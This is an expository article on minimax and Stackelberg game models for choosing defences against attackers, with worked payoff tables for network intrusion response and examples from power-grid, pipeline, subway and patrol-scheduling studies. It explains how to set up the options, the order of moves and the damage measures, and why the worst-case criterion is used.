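# Minimax models of attack and response: setting them up, simplifying them and paying for the computation

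## What a minimax model of attack and response is

A minimax model of attack and response is a two-player game in which an attacker picks from a set of attacks and a defender picks from a set of responses. The defender tries to minimize the worst damage the attacker can still do. People use these models to decide how to respond to intrusions into computer networks, where to harden a power grid, and when to send guards on patrol. The mathematics comes from game theory, and most of the work of making it usable comes from operations research and computer security.

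*Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002) describes a situation these models are for. On a small office network, traffic between the internet and the public web server suddenly doubles, and so does traffic between the web server and an internal file server. Someone may be attacking the file-transfer service. The administrator can take ten minutes to install a tool that detects sniffers (programs that record passwords as they cross the network), or can wait. The right choice depends on whether the intruder, if there is one, will continue or change course, which in turn depends on what the administrator does.

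### The parts of the game

A smaller version with invented numbers shows the parts of the model. An alert has revealed an intruder on the web server. The administrator has time for one response, either cleaning the web server or resetting the passwords on the internal machines. The intruder has time for one attack, either defacing the public website or using stolen passwords to move to the workstations. The table gives the damage in minutes of repair work.

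| | Deface the website | Move inward |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean the web server** | 20 | 60 |
| **Reset the passwords** | 80 | 20 |

The administrator and the intruder are the *players*. The *response set* is the list of rows, {clean, reset}, and the *attack set* is the list of columns, {deface, move inward}. The *damage function* D(r, a) assigns a number to each pair of response and attack, so D(clean, deface) = 20. A *pure strategy* is a single option, such as "clean". A *mixed strategy* is a choice among options with fixed probabilities, such as "clean with probability 0.6, reset with probability 0.4". A player's *best response* is the option that serves that player best against a given strategy of the other. This term applies to both players, although "response" otherwise refers to the administrator's options. For example, the intruder's best response to "clean" is to move inward.

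The game is *zero-sum* if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This is true here if the intruder wants only to waste the administrator's time, but not if the intruder wants to sell the data and doesn't care how long the repair takes. The *value* of a zero-sum game is the expected damage when both sides play optimally, which is 44 minutes for this table. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other observes it before choosing, as when an airport runs the same patrol pattern for months and a would-be attacker studies it.

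Real incidents last longer than one move, and the definition of a pure strategy allows for this. *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (von Neumann, 1928), the paper that founded the theory, defines a strategy as a complete plan, with a decision for every situation the player might meet. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, explains that because each plan covers every contingency, the players can choose their plans at the outset, neither knowing the other's choice. Chance events can also be removed by replacing the actual result with the expected one. Any finite two-player game, however many moves it has, can then be written as a single table like the one above. That table can have many rows, since an administrator with three possible responses to each of ten possible alerts has 3^10, or 59,049, complete plans.

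### Who moves first, and when it stops mattering

Suppose the intruder sees the administrator's response before acting. If the administrator cleans the server, the intruder moves inward and the damage is 60. If the administrator resets the passwords, the intruder defaces the website and the damage is 80. The administrator should therefore clean, and 60 is the *min-max damage*: the smallest worst case that a pure strategy can guarantee. Now reverse the order. If the administrator can see the attack coming, each attack meets the response that suits it and the damage is 20 either way. In general,

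max over a of min over r of D(r, a) ≤ min over r of max over a of D(r, a).

The left side is the damage when the attacker moves first, and the right side is the damage when the defender does. For any response r and any attack a, the smallest number in a's column is at most D(r, a), which is at most the largest number in r's row. So every column minimum is at most every row maximum, and the largest column minimum is at most the smallest row maximum. Moving first never helps in such a game, because the other side sees the move before choosing its own.

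Moving first sometimes does no harm. If cleaning the web server also cut the damage from an inward move to 15, the administrator would clean, the intruder would deface, and both sides of the inequality would equal 20. Neither player would want to switch after learning the other's choice. Many tables have no such pair of choices. Moitra, in a lecture course at MIT, uses the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Whatever they choose, one of them would want to switch. The intrusion table has no stable pair either, and the gap between 20 and 60 measures the value of knowing the other side's move.

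Von Neumann's theorem is that mixed strategies close this gap. Let the defender play response r with probability x(r) and the attacker play attack a with probability y(a). The expected damage is then the sum, over all pairs, of x(r) · y(a) · D(r, a). In every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many options,

min over x of max over y of expected damage = max over y of min over x of expected damage,

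and the common number is the value of the game.

A table with two rows and two columns can usually be solved by making the opponent indifferent between his two options, a method that Roth (2026) works through from both players' sides in *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*. If the administrator cleans with probability p, defacing causes expected damage 20p + 80(1 − p) and moving inward causes 60p + 20(1 − p). At p = 0.5 these are 50 and 40, so the intruder defaces and the administrator loses 50. At p = 0.6 both are 44, so the intruder gains nothing by choosing one attack over the other. Similarly, if the intruder defaces with probability 0.4, the expected damage is 44 whichever response the administrator chooses. Since the administrator can hold the expected damage to 44 and the intruder can force it up to 44, neither can hope for better against a competent opponent.

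A graph with p on the horizontal axis and damage on the vertical axis shows why pure strategies fall short. Each attack is a straight line, and the worst case is whichever line is higher, which makes a V with its lowest point at p = 0.6. The pure strategies are at the two ends, where the worst case is 80 or 60. With more responses and more attacks, the V becomes a many-sided bowl. At the bottom of the bowl, several attacks tie for worst, and no shift in the defender's probabilities lowers the damage from all of them at once. It follows, though this step needs a real proof, that the attacker can mix the tied attacks so that no shift lowers their average damage either. That mixture is the attacker's optimal strategy, and it guarantees exactly the damage at the bottom of the bowl.

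Roth proves the theorem another way, using repeated play. If the theorem were false, the attacker could guarantee damage v1 by moving second but only some smaller v2 by moving first. Over many rounds, the defender shifts probability towards the responses that would have done well so far, while the attacker sees the current probabilities and plays a best response to them. The attacker is moving second, so the average damage is at least v1. But some rules for shifting probability bring the average damage as close as one likes to what the best single response would have achieved in hindsight. The whole record of attacks can be treated as one mixed strategy, and some single response holds the average damage from it to v2 or less. The average damage would then have to be at least v1 and at most slightly above v2, which is impossible if there is a gap between them.

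The theorem's guarantee holds only if the outcome of the draw stays hidden until the intruder has committed to an attack, though the administrator can publish the probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, without increasing the expected damage. If the intruder can see the server go offline and then react, the min-max damage is 60 again. The figure of 44 is also an average, so the damage in a single incident can be higher. When both sides play optimally, there is a 16% chance that the administrator resets the passwords while the intruder defaces the website. The damage is then 80, which is more than could ever occur if the administrator always cleaned.

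### Where the models came from

Von Neumann presented his theorem at a seminar in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. He had wanted to analyse games with any number of players, from roulette to bridge, but could solve only those with two. The French mathematician Émile Borel had written about such games earlier in the 1920s, though according to Roth he had proved the result only for small tables and believed it false for larger ones. Von Neumann's proof was difficult and gave little help with calculation. Kjeldsen argues that he recognised the link to systems of linear inequalities only gradually, in the years up to 1944. That link matters in practice because the theorem can also be proved by linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Daskalakis (2017), in *The Minimax Theorem*, credits George Dantzig with this proof in the 1940s.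 It leads directly to efficient algorithms, so a defender who can write the table down can solve it.

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) studies games that move from state to state with probabilities that depend on the players' actions. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley also proved that such a game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state and not on how play reached it. This greatly simplifies intrusion response, because the defender needs a rule only for each state of the network, rather than for each possible history.

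Military planners came to the subject during the Cold War by asking which rail lines or bridges to cut so that an enemy could move as few supplies as possible. In the resulting *interdiction models*, an attacker disables parts of a system and the operator then runs what is left as well as possible. Operations researchers later asked instead which parts of their own power grids and pipelines to protect.

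In the late 2000s, security agencies began to use game models for routine scheduling. Los Angeles International Airport used them to randomise its vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshals and Coast Guard followed. The models are Stackelberg games, in which the agency moves first, because an attacker can watch the patrols for weeks before choosing a target. When the game is zero-sum, the minimax theorem implies that the agency loses nothing if the attacker learns the probabilities, provided he cannot learn which schedule was drawn for that day.

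### An early network game, and three ways for a model to fail

Lye and Wing's model is based on Shapley's. Their network has a web server, a file server and a workstation, and a state records what software runs on each machine, whether an intruder has taken over an account, whether data is lost, and how heavy the traffic is. Lye and Wing measure damage in minutes of the administrator's recovery time. For example, removing a compromised account and restarting the web server takes 10 minutes. For every state, the solution gives the probabilities with which each player chooses actions and the total damage to expect from then on. The expected damage is about 207 minutes starting from normal operation, 715 once an intruder has planted a sniffer on the web server, and 1,049 once the intruder controls the file server.

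In the model, if an intruder has broken into the web server, the administrator should remove the compromised account and restart the service at once with probability 0.67, and install a sniffer detector and keep watching with probability 0.19. The intruder does better on average to deface the site and leave than to stay for the more valuable data, because staying risks detection.

Lye and Wing's model is general-sum rather than strictly minimax, because some events harm the administrator more or less than they benefit the attacker. They therefore look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In most states one player's total gain nearly equals the other's total loss (210 against 207 in normal operation), so the game is close to zero-sum. However, a minimax strategy caps the expected damage whatever the attacker does, while the administrator's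 half of a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game does not guarantee this if the attacker has other aims or is playing a different equilibrium.

A model like this can go wrong in its assumptions, its size or its solution method, and Lye and Wing are open about all three. They set the probabilities of moving between states by intuition. They set the damage from stolen financial data at 999, a number chosen to mean "very high". They give the administrator no actions in states where he cannot see that an intruder has taken over an account, which avoids the hard question of how he should act when he only suspects an intrusion. *A survey on game-theoretic approaches for intrusion detection and response optimization* also criticises the hypotheses in the field's models and the methods researchers use to validate them.

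Three machines and a coarse measure of traffic already produce about 4 billion states. Lye and Wing kept 18, which they listed by hand from three attack scenarios. This made the game solvable, but it added the further assumption that no attack passes through a discarded state.

Even those 18 states, with three actions per player in each state, took about 45 minutes to solve on a 600 MHz Pentium III. The method was a non-linear program, which is much harder to solve than the linear programs used for a zero-sum table. It found one equilibrium, but the game may have several.

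## Setting up the game: options, order of moves and damage

Before solving the game, the modeller has to decide what the table's rows, columns and numbers represent. Suppose an intruder has access to a small company's file server and also holds a stolen staff password. He can encrypt the server and demand a ransom (a1), copy the customer records, which are in a database elsewhere (a2), or deface the company's website (a3). The administrator can isolate the server from the network, reset all credentials, or keep watching. The table gives invented damage figures in thousands of dollars, including the cost of the response.

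| | a1: encrypt the file server | a2: copy customer records | a3: deface the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolate the server** | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| **Reset all credentials** | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| **Keep watching** | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Isolating the server stops the encryption early, but the stolen password still works. Resetting the password locks the intruder out of the database but does not stop a program already running on the server.

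Watching leads to more damage than isolating in every column (100 against 20, 100 against 80, and 60 against 50), so isolating *dominates* watching. If a mixed strategy gives watching a probability of 0.1, moving that 0.1 to isolating lowers the expected damage by at least 1, whatever the intruder does, because the smallest of the three differences is 10. No optimal strategy therefore uses watching, and the administrator can remove the third row and choose between the two remaining responses.

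Real administrators often wait and watch, for two reasons that the table leaves out. Some hope to learn more, but a table with a single move cannot capture the value of what they learn. Others suspect a false alarm. Adding a fourth column for "no intruder" would not change the solution or justify choosing the third row, because an attacker who maximises damage never picks a column in which every number is lower than in the column for encryption. To account for false alarms, the modeller needs a probability that the alarm is real, which a plain minimax table does not include.

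### What counts as one attack or one response

Each player picks exactly one option, so an option has to be a whole plan. If the intruder has time to both encrypt the server and copy the records, "encrypt and copy" needs its own column. Three basic actions already give seven possible combinations.

*A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (Helfrich and Grass, 2026) models attacks on hospitals in Germany with an *attack graph*. Its points are levels of access an attacker might hold, such as control of a workstation, and its arrows are actions that lead from one level to the next. Earlier work on such graphs defined an attack as a single path from the entry point to one target. Helfrich and Grass allow the path to branch, so that one attack can reach targets in several hospitals at once. The older definition would exclude the coordinated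 attacks they worry about from the attack set.

In models for scheduling guards, a response is a complete deployment of the guards. *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, gives an example with two guards and four targets, so the defender has six possible deployments and the attacker has four possible attacks. Listing both players' payoffs for every combination would take 48 numbers. Most such models need only 16 because they assume that the payoff depends only on which target the attacker hits and whether a guard covers it. Under this assumption, the model can't represent a target that matters more when another has also been disabled.

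A model of a physical system has to specify what one strike destroys. In a power-grid example, *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) treats two lines on the same towers as one target, because bringing down the towers cuts both lines. *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) generalises this to *target groups*, such as the pipes, pumps and tanks of one refinery, or machines that share an electricity supply. A model that lists these parts as separate targets counts one explosion as several strikes, and so understates what the attacker can do.

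"Do nothing" is worth including among the defender's options, even if it later turns out to be dominated, because it gives a baseline for the others. Alderson and colleagues give the defender this option for every component. The modeller also has to separate the defender's actions before an attack from those after it. In the hospital model, a hospital can send procedures to a neighbour during an attack only if the two signed a cooperation agreement beforehand.

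### How much the attacker can do

Without a limit on the attacker, the worst case is always that he takes every action available. In Helfrich and Grass's model, an unrestricted attacker would reach every target, which they consider too pessimistic to be useful. Firewalls and staff training would also make no difference to the attack, because they work in the model by making attacks more laborious. The model therefore limits the attacker to a budget. Each step in the attack graph has an effort score, and the total for all the steps in an attack can't exceed the budget. A security measure raises the scores of the steps it hinders, so the attacker has less left for the others.

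For physical attacks, the attacker's budget can be a number of people. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, assume that ten people attack a section of the US power grid. One person can destroy a line, two can destroy a transformer, and three can destroy a substation. The most damaging plan their software found uses all ten people to attack three substations and one line.

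Nobody knows the attacker's real budget, so modellers usually solve the model for a range of budgets. Alderson and colleagues do this for the Soviet rail network of 1955, which could carry 163,000 tons from one end to the other. Four well-chosen cuts reduce this to about 50,000 tons, and seven reduce it to zero. If the operator first makes the best six sections of track invulnerable, four cuts leave just over 80,000 tons. Results for a range of budgets are more informative than any single worst case, but each budget requires a separate solution. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of three-level models for power grids, in which the modeller must fix both sides' budgets in advance and run the model again whenever either changes.

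If the modeller settles on one figure for the attacker's budget, it should be a high one, because the min-max damage is a guaranteed limit only for attackers within that budget. An attacker with one more team of saboteurs than assumed could exceed it.

### Who moves first, and who sees what

The order of moves should follow from what each side can observe before it commits. Attackers can see a concrete wall around a substation, so the defender moves first and the attacker responds. Brown and colleagues assume that attackers can see everything. They cite a captured al Qaeda manual, which says that public sources yield at least 80% of the information needed about an enemy, and add that in their experience the figure is often 100%. They also argue that the assumption is prudent, since an attacker who knows less about the system can do no more damage than one with perfect knowledge.

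When guards patrol, the defender instead commits to a mixed strategy. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the standard justification that the defender has to choose a course of action every day, and so over time reveals how often it chooses each one.

According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), many attackers do little surveillance, and the Stackelberg order is wrong for modelling them. Modellers tend to use simultaneous moves when the defences are confidential, as in much work on terrorism, and for contests between malware and network defenders.

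The order of moves doesn't matter if the game is zero-sum and the defender can randomise in secret, by von Neumann's theorem. In other games it can matter, because a defender who commits first can sometimes steer the attacker towards a less harmful target by playing something that would otherwise be a mistake. For guard scheduling, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that the defender's optimal Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, provided that any part of a permitted patrol is itself a permitted patrol. The defender can then play the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether anyone is watching. More caution is needed outside such cases. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) warns that noisy observation or partial commitment can erase the practical difference between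 moving first and moving together, or even reverse the usual comparisons.

A study of the border at Yuma, Arizona, which Brown and colleagues report, shows how much visibility can be worth. An infiltrator picks the route on which he is least likely to meet a sensor or a patrol. With the existing defences, the chance of detecting him was 0.04. Adding a checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 road segments, all in plain view, raised it only to 0.07, because he could plan around them. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the route he was expected to take raised it to 0.6. The last figure depends on his not knowing, and Brown and colleagues accept that infiltrators would eventually catch on. They suggest that the theory of two-person zero-sum games may then be needed, by which they mean games with secret choices. (The payoffs in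 their own models are already zero-sum, since both sides care about the same number.)

In the file-server game, the intruder moves second if he is working at a keyboard, because he will notice when the server drops off the network. If he has already launched a program that runs by itself, he has also committed to his move, and the game is better modeled with simultaneous moves.

### What the damage number measures

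Finding a minimax solution requires comparing numbers across columns, so damage from encrypted files, stolen records and a defaced website must be measured in the same unit. Multiplying every entry by ten changes no strategy, but changing the entries relative to one another can. If copying the records after the administrator isolates the server caused damage of 95 rather than 80, the worst case for isolating would exceed the worst case for resetting, which is 90.

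The natural unit of damage depends on what the system is for. Alderson and colleagues suggest average travel time for a highway network, and the cost of generation plus the economic cost of unmet demand for a power grid. Adding those two costs requires a price for unmet demand. In the example with ten attackers, Brown and colleagues charge $1,000 for every megawatt-hour that customers want and don't get, while generating one costs $10. The worst attack leaves 356 gigawatt-hours undelivered, so it costs about $356 million. Helfrich and Grass count the procedures that hospitals delay or fail to provide in time. They combine six measures, covering the total loss, the time to recover and the worst moment, into a weighted sum. The weights, like the price of unmet demand, are a judgement about what matters.

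The period over which damage is added up can change the ranking of attacks. Alderson and colleagues compare two hypothetical events. One shuts a system down completely for a couple of days, and the system recovers fully by day nine. The other causes a 45% outage at first, but 20% of the system is still out after three weeks. The complete shutdown ranks as worse if the model counts only the first day's losses, but may well rank second if it counts losses over several months.

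Many models assume that a defended target is perfectly safe, which keeps the damage function simple. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) includes a version for air attacks in which defence can fail. Suppose one attacking unit heads for each site, site k is worth cₖ, and the defender assigns xₖ interceptors to it, each of which stops the attacker with probability p. The expected damage is the sum over all sites of cₖ(1 − p)^xₖ. With p = 0.5, each additional interceptor halves the remaining expected loss at a site.

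The attacker may value outcomes on a different scale. The minimax cap on the damage still holds, and the defender may do better than the model predicts. A modeller who knows the attacker's aims can try to exploit them by giving each side its own payoffs, as in the guard-scheduling models, but must then estimate twice as many numbers.

### Whether to count the cost of the response

The defender's spending can either count against a budget that limits the response set or be added to the damage function. Alderson and colleagues count the cost of building a defence against a budget, but add the extra cost of operating with it, such as delays at a security checkpoint, to the damage function. A budget makes sense when someone has already set the money aside and can't spend it on repairs. When the same company pays for both the response and the damage, both costs should go into the damage function.

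The file-server table uses the second approach. Suppose isolating the server costs 10 in lost work, resetting all credentials costs 25, and watching costs nothing. Without these costs, the row for isolating would be 10, 70, 40 and the row for resetting 65, 5, 25. The worst cases would be 70 and 65, so an administrator limited to pure strategies would reset the credentials. With the costs included, the worst cases are 80 and 90, so he should isolate the server.

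The game can still be treated as zero-sum when the damage figure includes the harm done by the response itself, such as the hours that staff spend choosing new passwords. The intruder gains nothing from this harm, but it is the same in every column of the response's row, so it can't affect which column is best for him, whatever mixture of rows he faces. He therefore behaves as he would if he wanted to maximise the whole figure.

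### Three nested models

In the file-server game, the modeller can enter the damage directly in the table. This is much harder for a pipeline network or a power grid, because the damage depends on how well the operator reroutes the flow after the attack. Brown and colleagues therefore nest one optimisation inside another. They use three forms, and some letters change meaning between them.

| Form | Defence plan | Attack plan | Operation of the system |
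|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker-defender | none | x | y |
| Defender-attacker | x | y | none |
| Defender-attacker-defender | w | x | y |

The *attacker-defender* model, which is the interdiction model under another name, is

max over x in X of min over y in Y(x) of c·y.

The attack plan x has one entry for each asset, with xₖ = 1 if the attacker hits asset k and xₖ = 0 otherwise. X is the set of attack plans his resources allow. The operating plan y lists how much the operator does of each activity, and Y(x) is the set of operating plans still possible after attack x. The vector c lists the cost per unit of each activity, so c·y is the total operating cost. After any attack x, the operator chooses the plan in Y(x) with the lowest total cost. The attacker chooses the plan in X that makes this lowest cost as high as possible.

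The "defender" here is the system's operator, who keeps the oil or electricity flowing after the attack but does not fortify or guard the system. Brown and colleagues admit that the word is misleading and keep the usual term only because "system operator" would be awkward.

In Brown and colleagues' oil-pipeline example, the operating plan consists of the flow through each segment, the supply that goes unused and the demand that goes unmet. Each barrel shipped has a cost, and each barrel of unmet demand has a higher penalty, such as the price of buying the oil elsewhere. Flows must balance at every junction and stay within each segment's capacity. The attacker has at most T squads, so the entries of x add up to at most T. Brown and colleagues model an attack on a segment by adding the penalty for unmet demand to the cost of using that segment. Sending oil through it then costs more than failing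 to deliver, so the operator leaves it idle. This gives the same result as setting the segment's capacity to zero, but makes the problem easier to solve.

In their earlier tutorial, Brown and colleagues apply this kind of model to Saudi Arabia's crude-oil pipelines. The max and the min swap because the operator maximises output rather than minimising cost. The most damaging single attack reduces capacity from about 10 million barrels a day to 8.7 million, the most damaging pair to 5.8 million and the most damaging three to 3.7 million.

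The *defender-attacker* model reverses the order:

min over x in X of max over y in Y of the sum over k of (cₖ + xₖpₖ)yₖ.

Now xₖ = 1 if the defender protects asset k, and yₖ = 1 if the attacker hits it. X and Y are the sets of defence and attack plans that each side has the resources to carry out. The attacker gains cₖ by hitting asset k when it is unprotected, and protecting it changes that gain by pₖ, which is zero or negative. This is the same kind of game as the file-server table, but with D(x, y) given by a formula instead of a list.

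In the subway example, a city has M stations, the attacker sends teams to b of them, and the defender guards m of them with one team each. A guarded station is perfectly safe, so pₖ = −cₖ and the bracket becomes zero when xₖ = 1. Suppose there are five stations, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each side has two teams. The defender should guard the stations worth 10 and 8, because any other choice leaves the attacker a more valuable pair. The attacker will then hit the stations worth 6 and 4, and the damage is 10.

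The *defender-attacker-defender* model puts a layer of protection around the attacker-defender model:

min over w in W of max over x in X(w) of min over y in Y(x) of c·y.

Here w is the defence plan, with wₖ = 1 if the defender hardens asset k before the attack. W is the set of plans within the defence budget, and X(w) is the set of attacks that remain possible under plan w. The other symbols mean the same as in the attacker-defender model. The innermost minimum gives the damage D(w, x), which is the lowest operating cost after defence w and attack x. The whole expression is therefore the familiar min over w of max over x of D(w, x).

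Brown and colleagues test this form on a standard example of a power grid with 69 lines, where the attacker can cut four lines and the defender can protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack costs $915,023 an hour. The best defence reduces this to $421,028, though it protects only two of the four lines cut in that attack. If a planner instead protects all four and places the other four defences as well as possible, the worst attack costs $538,192 an hour, almost 28% more than the optimum.

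The defender-attacker form is usually the better choice when the modeller can value each asset without simulating the system, since three-level problems are much harder and generally need decomposition methods. If rerouting matters, the third level is worth the extra difficulty. Alderson and colleagues advise first modelling how the operator runs the system on a normal day, then adding the attacks, and finally the defences. In their experience, most of the work is in building the operator's model.

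### Why a ranked list of assets is a poor substitute

A simpler approach would be to rank the assets by importance and protect as many as the budget allows, starting at the top. According to Brown and colleagues, the US military typically draws up such prioritised lists. They object that a list always chooses n + 1 assets by adding one to the n it had already chosen, whereas the best set of n + 1 assets to protect may have none in common with the best set of n.

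They illustrate this with a town that is buying bomb-disposal trucks. If the town can afford only one truck, it should station it in the centre, but if it can afford two, it should station them in two quite different places. Suppose the town stretches along a 100 km road. One truck at the 50 km mark is never more than 50 km from a bomb. With two trucks, at 25 km and 75 km, the nearest is never more than 25 km away. But if the town follows the list, keeping the first truck at 50 km and adding a second anywhere, at least one end of the road is still 50 km from the nearest truck, so the second truck doesn't improve the worst case.

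The same thing happens with attacks. In the earlier tutorial, Brown and colleagues describe an analysis of a large US airline. The most damaging single airport to close was "City A", but the most damaging pair was B and C.

A list works in the subway example, where the best stations to guard are always the most valuable ones, because the damage is a plain sum and the value of one station doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Lists fail when assets can replace each other or depend on each other, which is normal in a network. Alderson and colleagues do report a real power system in which the best defences happened to be nested, so that the best plan for a larger budget included every substation protected under a smaller one. They found this out by solving the full model for each budget. Forcing the answers into a list may make them easier to present to officials, but one can't know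 how much worse the resulting defence is without solving the unrestricted problem too.

### Mistakes in the set-up, and how they show

Leaving out an attack can only make the defender look safer than he is, because the maximum over a shorter list can't be larger. If the modeller forgets that the intruder could copy the customer records, isolating the server is at least as good as resetting credentials against both remaining attacks. The model's solution is then to isolate every time, with a predicted damage of no more than 50, when the true worst case is 80. The modeller should be suspicious of a solution that relies on a single response and predicts surprisingly little damage. He can check it by showing the recommended response to someone who knows the system and asking how they would beat it. Forgetting a response can only make the defender look worse off than he is.

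Counting damage twice is easy when the damage function is a sum. Suppose a factory needs two machines and stops if either one fails. Adding up the loss from each machine gives two stopped factories when the attacker hits both. The sign of this is that an attack on everything costs more than everything is worth. Brown and colleagues suggest a constraint to prevent it. If the two machines are assets j and k, the attacker may hit at most one of them, so yⱼ + yₖ ≤ 1, and he collects the loss once. (They print the constraint with x, but in the defender-attacker model x is the defence plan, and the argument only works for the attack plan.)

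A modeller can also count response costs twice, for instance by adding staff time to cell estimates that already include it. In the file-server game, this would change the row for resetting credentials to 115, 55 and 75. Watching would then look better than resetting against two of the three attacks. Double counting is worth checking for if doing nothing starts to look attractive.

A response may also come too late. The entry of 30 in the table is right only if a credential reset cuts off the intruder before he has copied much. If the reset takes a day and the copying takes an hour, the company suffers the full loss of 100 and also pays 25 for the reset, so the entry should be 125. Isolating the server is then at least as good in every column, and resetting can be dropped from the game. After a real incident, this error shows up as damage far above the figure in the table even though the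 response went to plan. The modeller can catch it earlier by writing down how long the response and the attack take in each cell. Helfrich and Grass build the delay into their model. When one hospital shifts procedures to another, the extra capacity becomes available only after a set number of time steps.

Delays sometimes occur outside the model. In their earlier tutorial, Brown and colleagues describe a model for placing three detectors in the Washington subway to minimise the time before one of them picks up a chemical, biological or radiological agent. In the worst case this takes 31 minutes. That includes only the time the agent takes to reach a detector, and they warn that with the detectors then available, confirming that a suspicious substance was dangerous could take many hours.

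## Choosing the criterion: why minimise the maximum damage

Once the file server's administrator has filled in the table, he still needs a rule for choosing a row. Here is the table again, in thousands of dollars, with the worst case for each response.

| | a1: encrypt the file server | a2: copy customer records | a3: deface the website | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolate the server** | 20 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
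| **Reset all credentials** | 90 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| **Keep watching** | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

Isolating has the smallest worst case, so the min-max damage is 80. The administrator can lower the worst-case expected damage by choosing at random, isolating with probability p and resetting with probability 1 − p. Encryption then causes expected damage of 90 − 70p, copying causes 30 + 50p, and defacing causes 50 whatever p is. At p = 1/2, encryption and copying both cause 55, and any other p raises one of them above 55.

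The intruder can also guarantee expected damage of at least 55 by encrypting with probability 5/12 and copying with probability 7/12. The expected damage is then 55 if the administrator isolates or resets, and 100 if he watches. The value of the game is therefore 55.

### When the defender can toss a coin

Like the 44 minutes in the earlier intrusion game, the figure of 55 is an average and depends on keeping the draw secret. An average suits decisions that recur often, such as daily patrols or the hundreds of similar incidents a security company handles in a year, because the defender's average loss will then be close to the expected damage.

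In a single incident, the spread of the damage matters too. When both sides play optimally, the damage is 20, 30, 80 or 90, and it is 90 in five cases out of 24. An administrator who always isolates never loses more than 80. If a loss above 85 would bankrupt the company, he should isolate, even though an intruder who expects this will copy the records and cause the full 80.

Randomising does not help with defences that the attacker can inspect, such as a wall around a substation. For these, the defender has to compare pure responses by their worst cases, as Brown and colleagues do in their models of hardened infrastructure.

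### The argument for the worst case

The argument for minimising the maximum damage has three premises:

1. The attacker adapts to the defence.
2. The defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, or how much he wants it.
3. The damage function covers everything the attacker can do.

Let r* be the min-max response and V the min-max damage. Then the damage D(r*, a) is at most V for every attack a in the attack set, whatever the attacker wants.

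The bound depends only on the premise about coverage, so it holds even if the attacker chooses at random. The premises about adaptation and unknown aims are reasons for a defender to want a bound rather than a forecast of the most likely attack.

**Does the attacker adapt?** Brown and colleagues contrast attacks with the random failures that reliability engineers study. Power companies routinely check that a grid can still meet demand after any one component fails. This is a sensible test for random failures, which seldom disable several critical components at once, but an attacker can deliberately target several. In Brown and colleagues' model of the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, an underground store of crude oil, destroying two components, the storage sites, cuts output to zero.

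Many attackers hardly study their targets, which is an objection to minimising the maximum damage. Musman and Turner (2018), in *A Game Oriented Approach to Minimizing Cybersecurity Risk*, reply that they are choosing defences for computer networks that will stay in place for years, and attackers can learn a lot about a system in that time. They accept that a defender who wants to deceive or delay an attacker in the short term needs a different game, so their reply is weaker for an administrator dealing with a single intruder over an afternoon.

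If the attacker doesn't adapt, the bound still holds, but minimising the maximum damage may lead to much more damage than another response would. For example, an intruder who only knows how to copy records causes damage of 80 if the administrator isolates the server, and 30 if he resets the credentials.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, show that defending against chance and defending against a strategic attacker require opposite ways of spending a budget. They assume that each unit of protection reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is then to concentrate the budget on the sites where it achieves the most, while the best policy against a strategic attacker is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the money in proportion to risk.

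A small example with invented numbers shows how much damage the wrong criterion can add. One site would suffer damage of 100 and another 80. Each unit of budget reduces the damage by 2 at the first site or by 3 at the second, and there are 20 units to spend. If an accident is equally likely at either site, all 20 units should go to the second, which leaves damages of 100 and 20 and an average of 60. An attacker would then hit the undefended site and cause damage of 100. Against an attacker, the defender should spend 16 units on the first site and 4 on the second, which leaves 68 at both. Treating an accident as an attack therefore adds 8 to the average damage, while treating an attack as an accident adds 32 to the damage the attacker can cause.

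Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009), in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, argue that nobody can identify an adversary's exact motivation before he attacks. They think it is probably better to prepare for the worst attack, by some objective measure, than to guess at his motives, because a wrong guess may overlook a devastating attack. They allow that a defender who learns the motives with certainty can use a model in which the two sides' objectives aren't direct opposites.

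The maximum damage is an upper bound whatever the attacker wants, because an attacker with a different aim can do no more than the maximum. The assumption that he wants to do as much harm as possible is a guess about motives if it is used as a forecast, so the worst attack in the model shouldn't be read as a prediction of where he will attack. For example, Brown and colleagues have modelled dissatisfied labour unions as attackers who maximise damage. A union usually wants a settlement, so such a model gives an upper bound on the damage from a strike, but probably a poor estimate of it.

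**Does the damage function cover everything the attacker can do?** The argument depends most on this premise, which is never quite true. Salmeron and colleagues leave out cascading failures, in which one overloaded line after another shuts down in the hours after an attack, because operators can recover from a cascade within hours or days, whereas replacing a damaged transformer can take weeks or months. Their result is therefore the worst medium- and long-term damage only.

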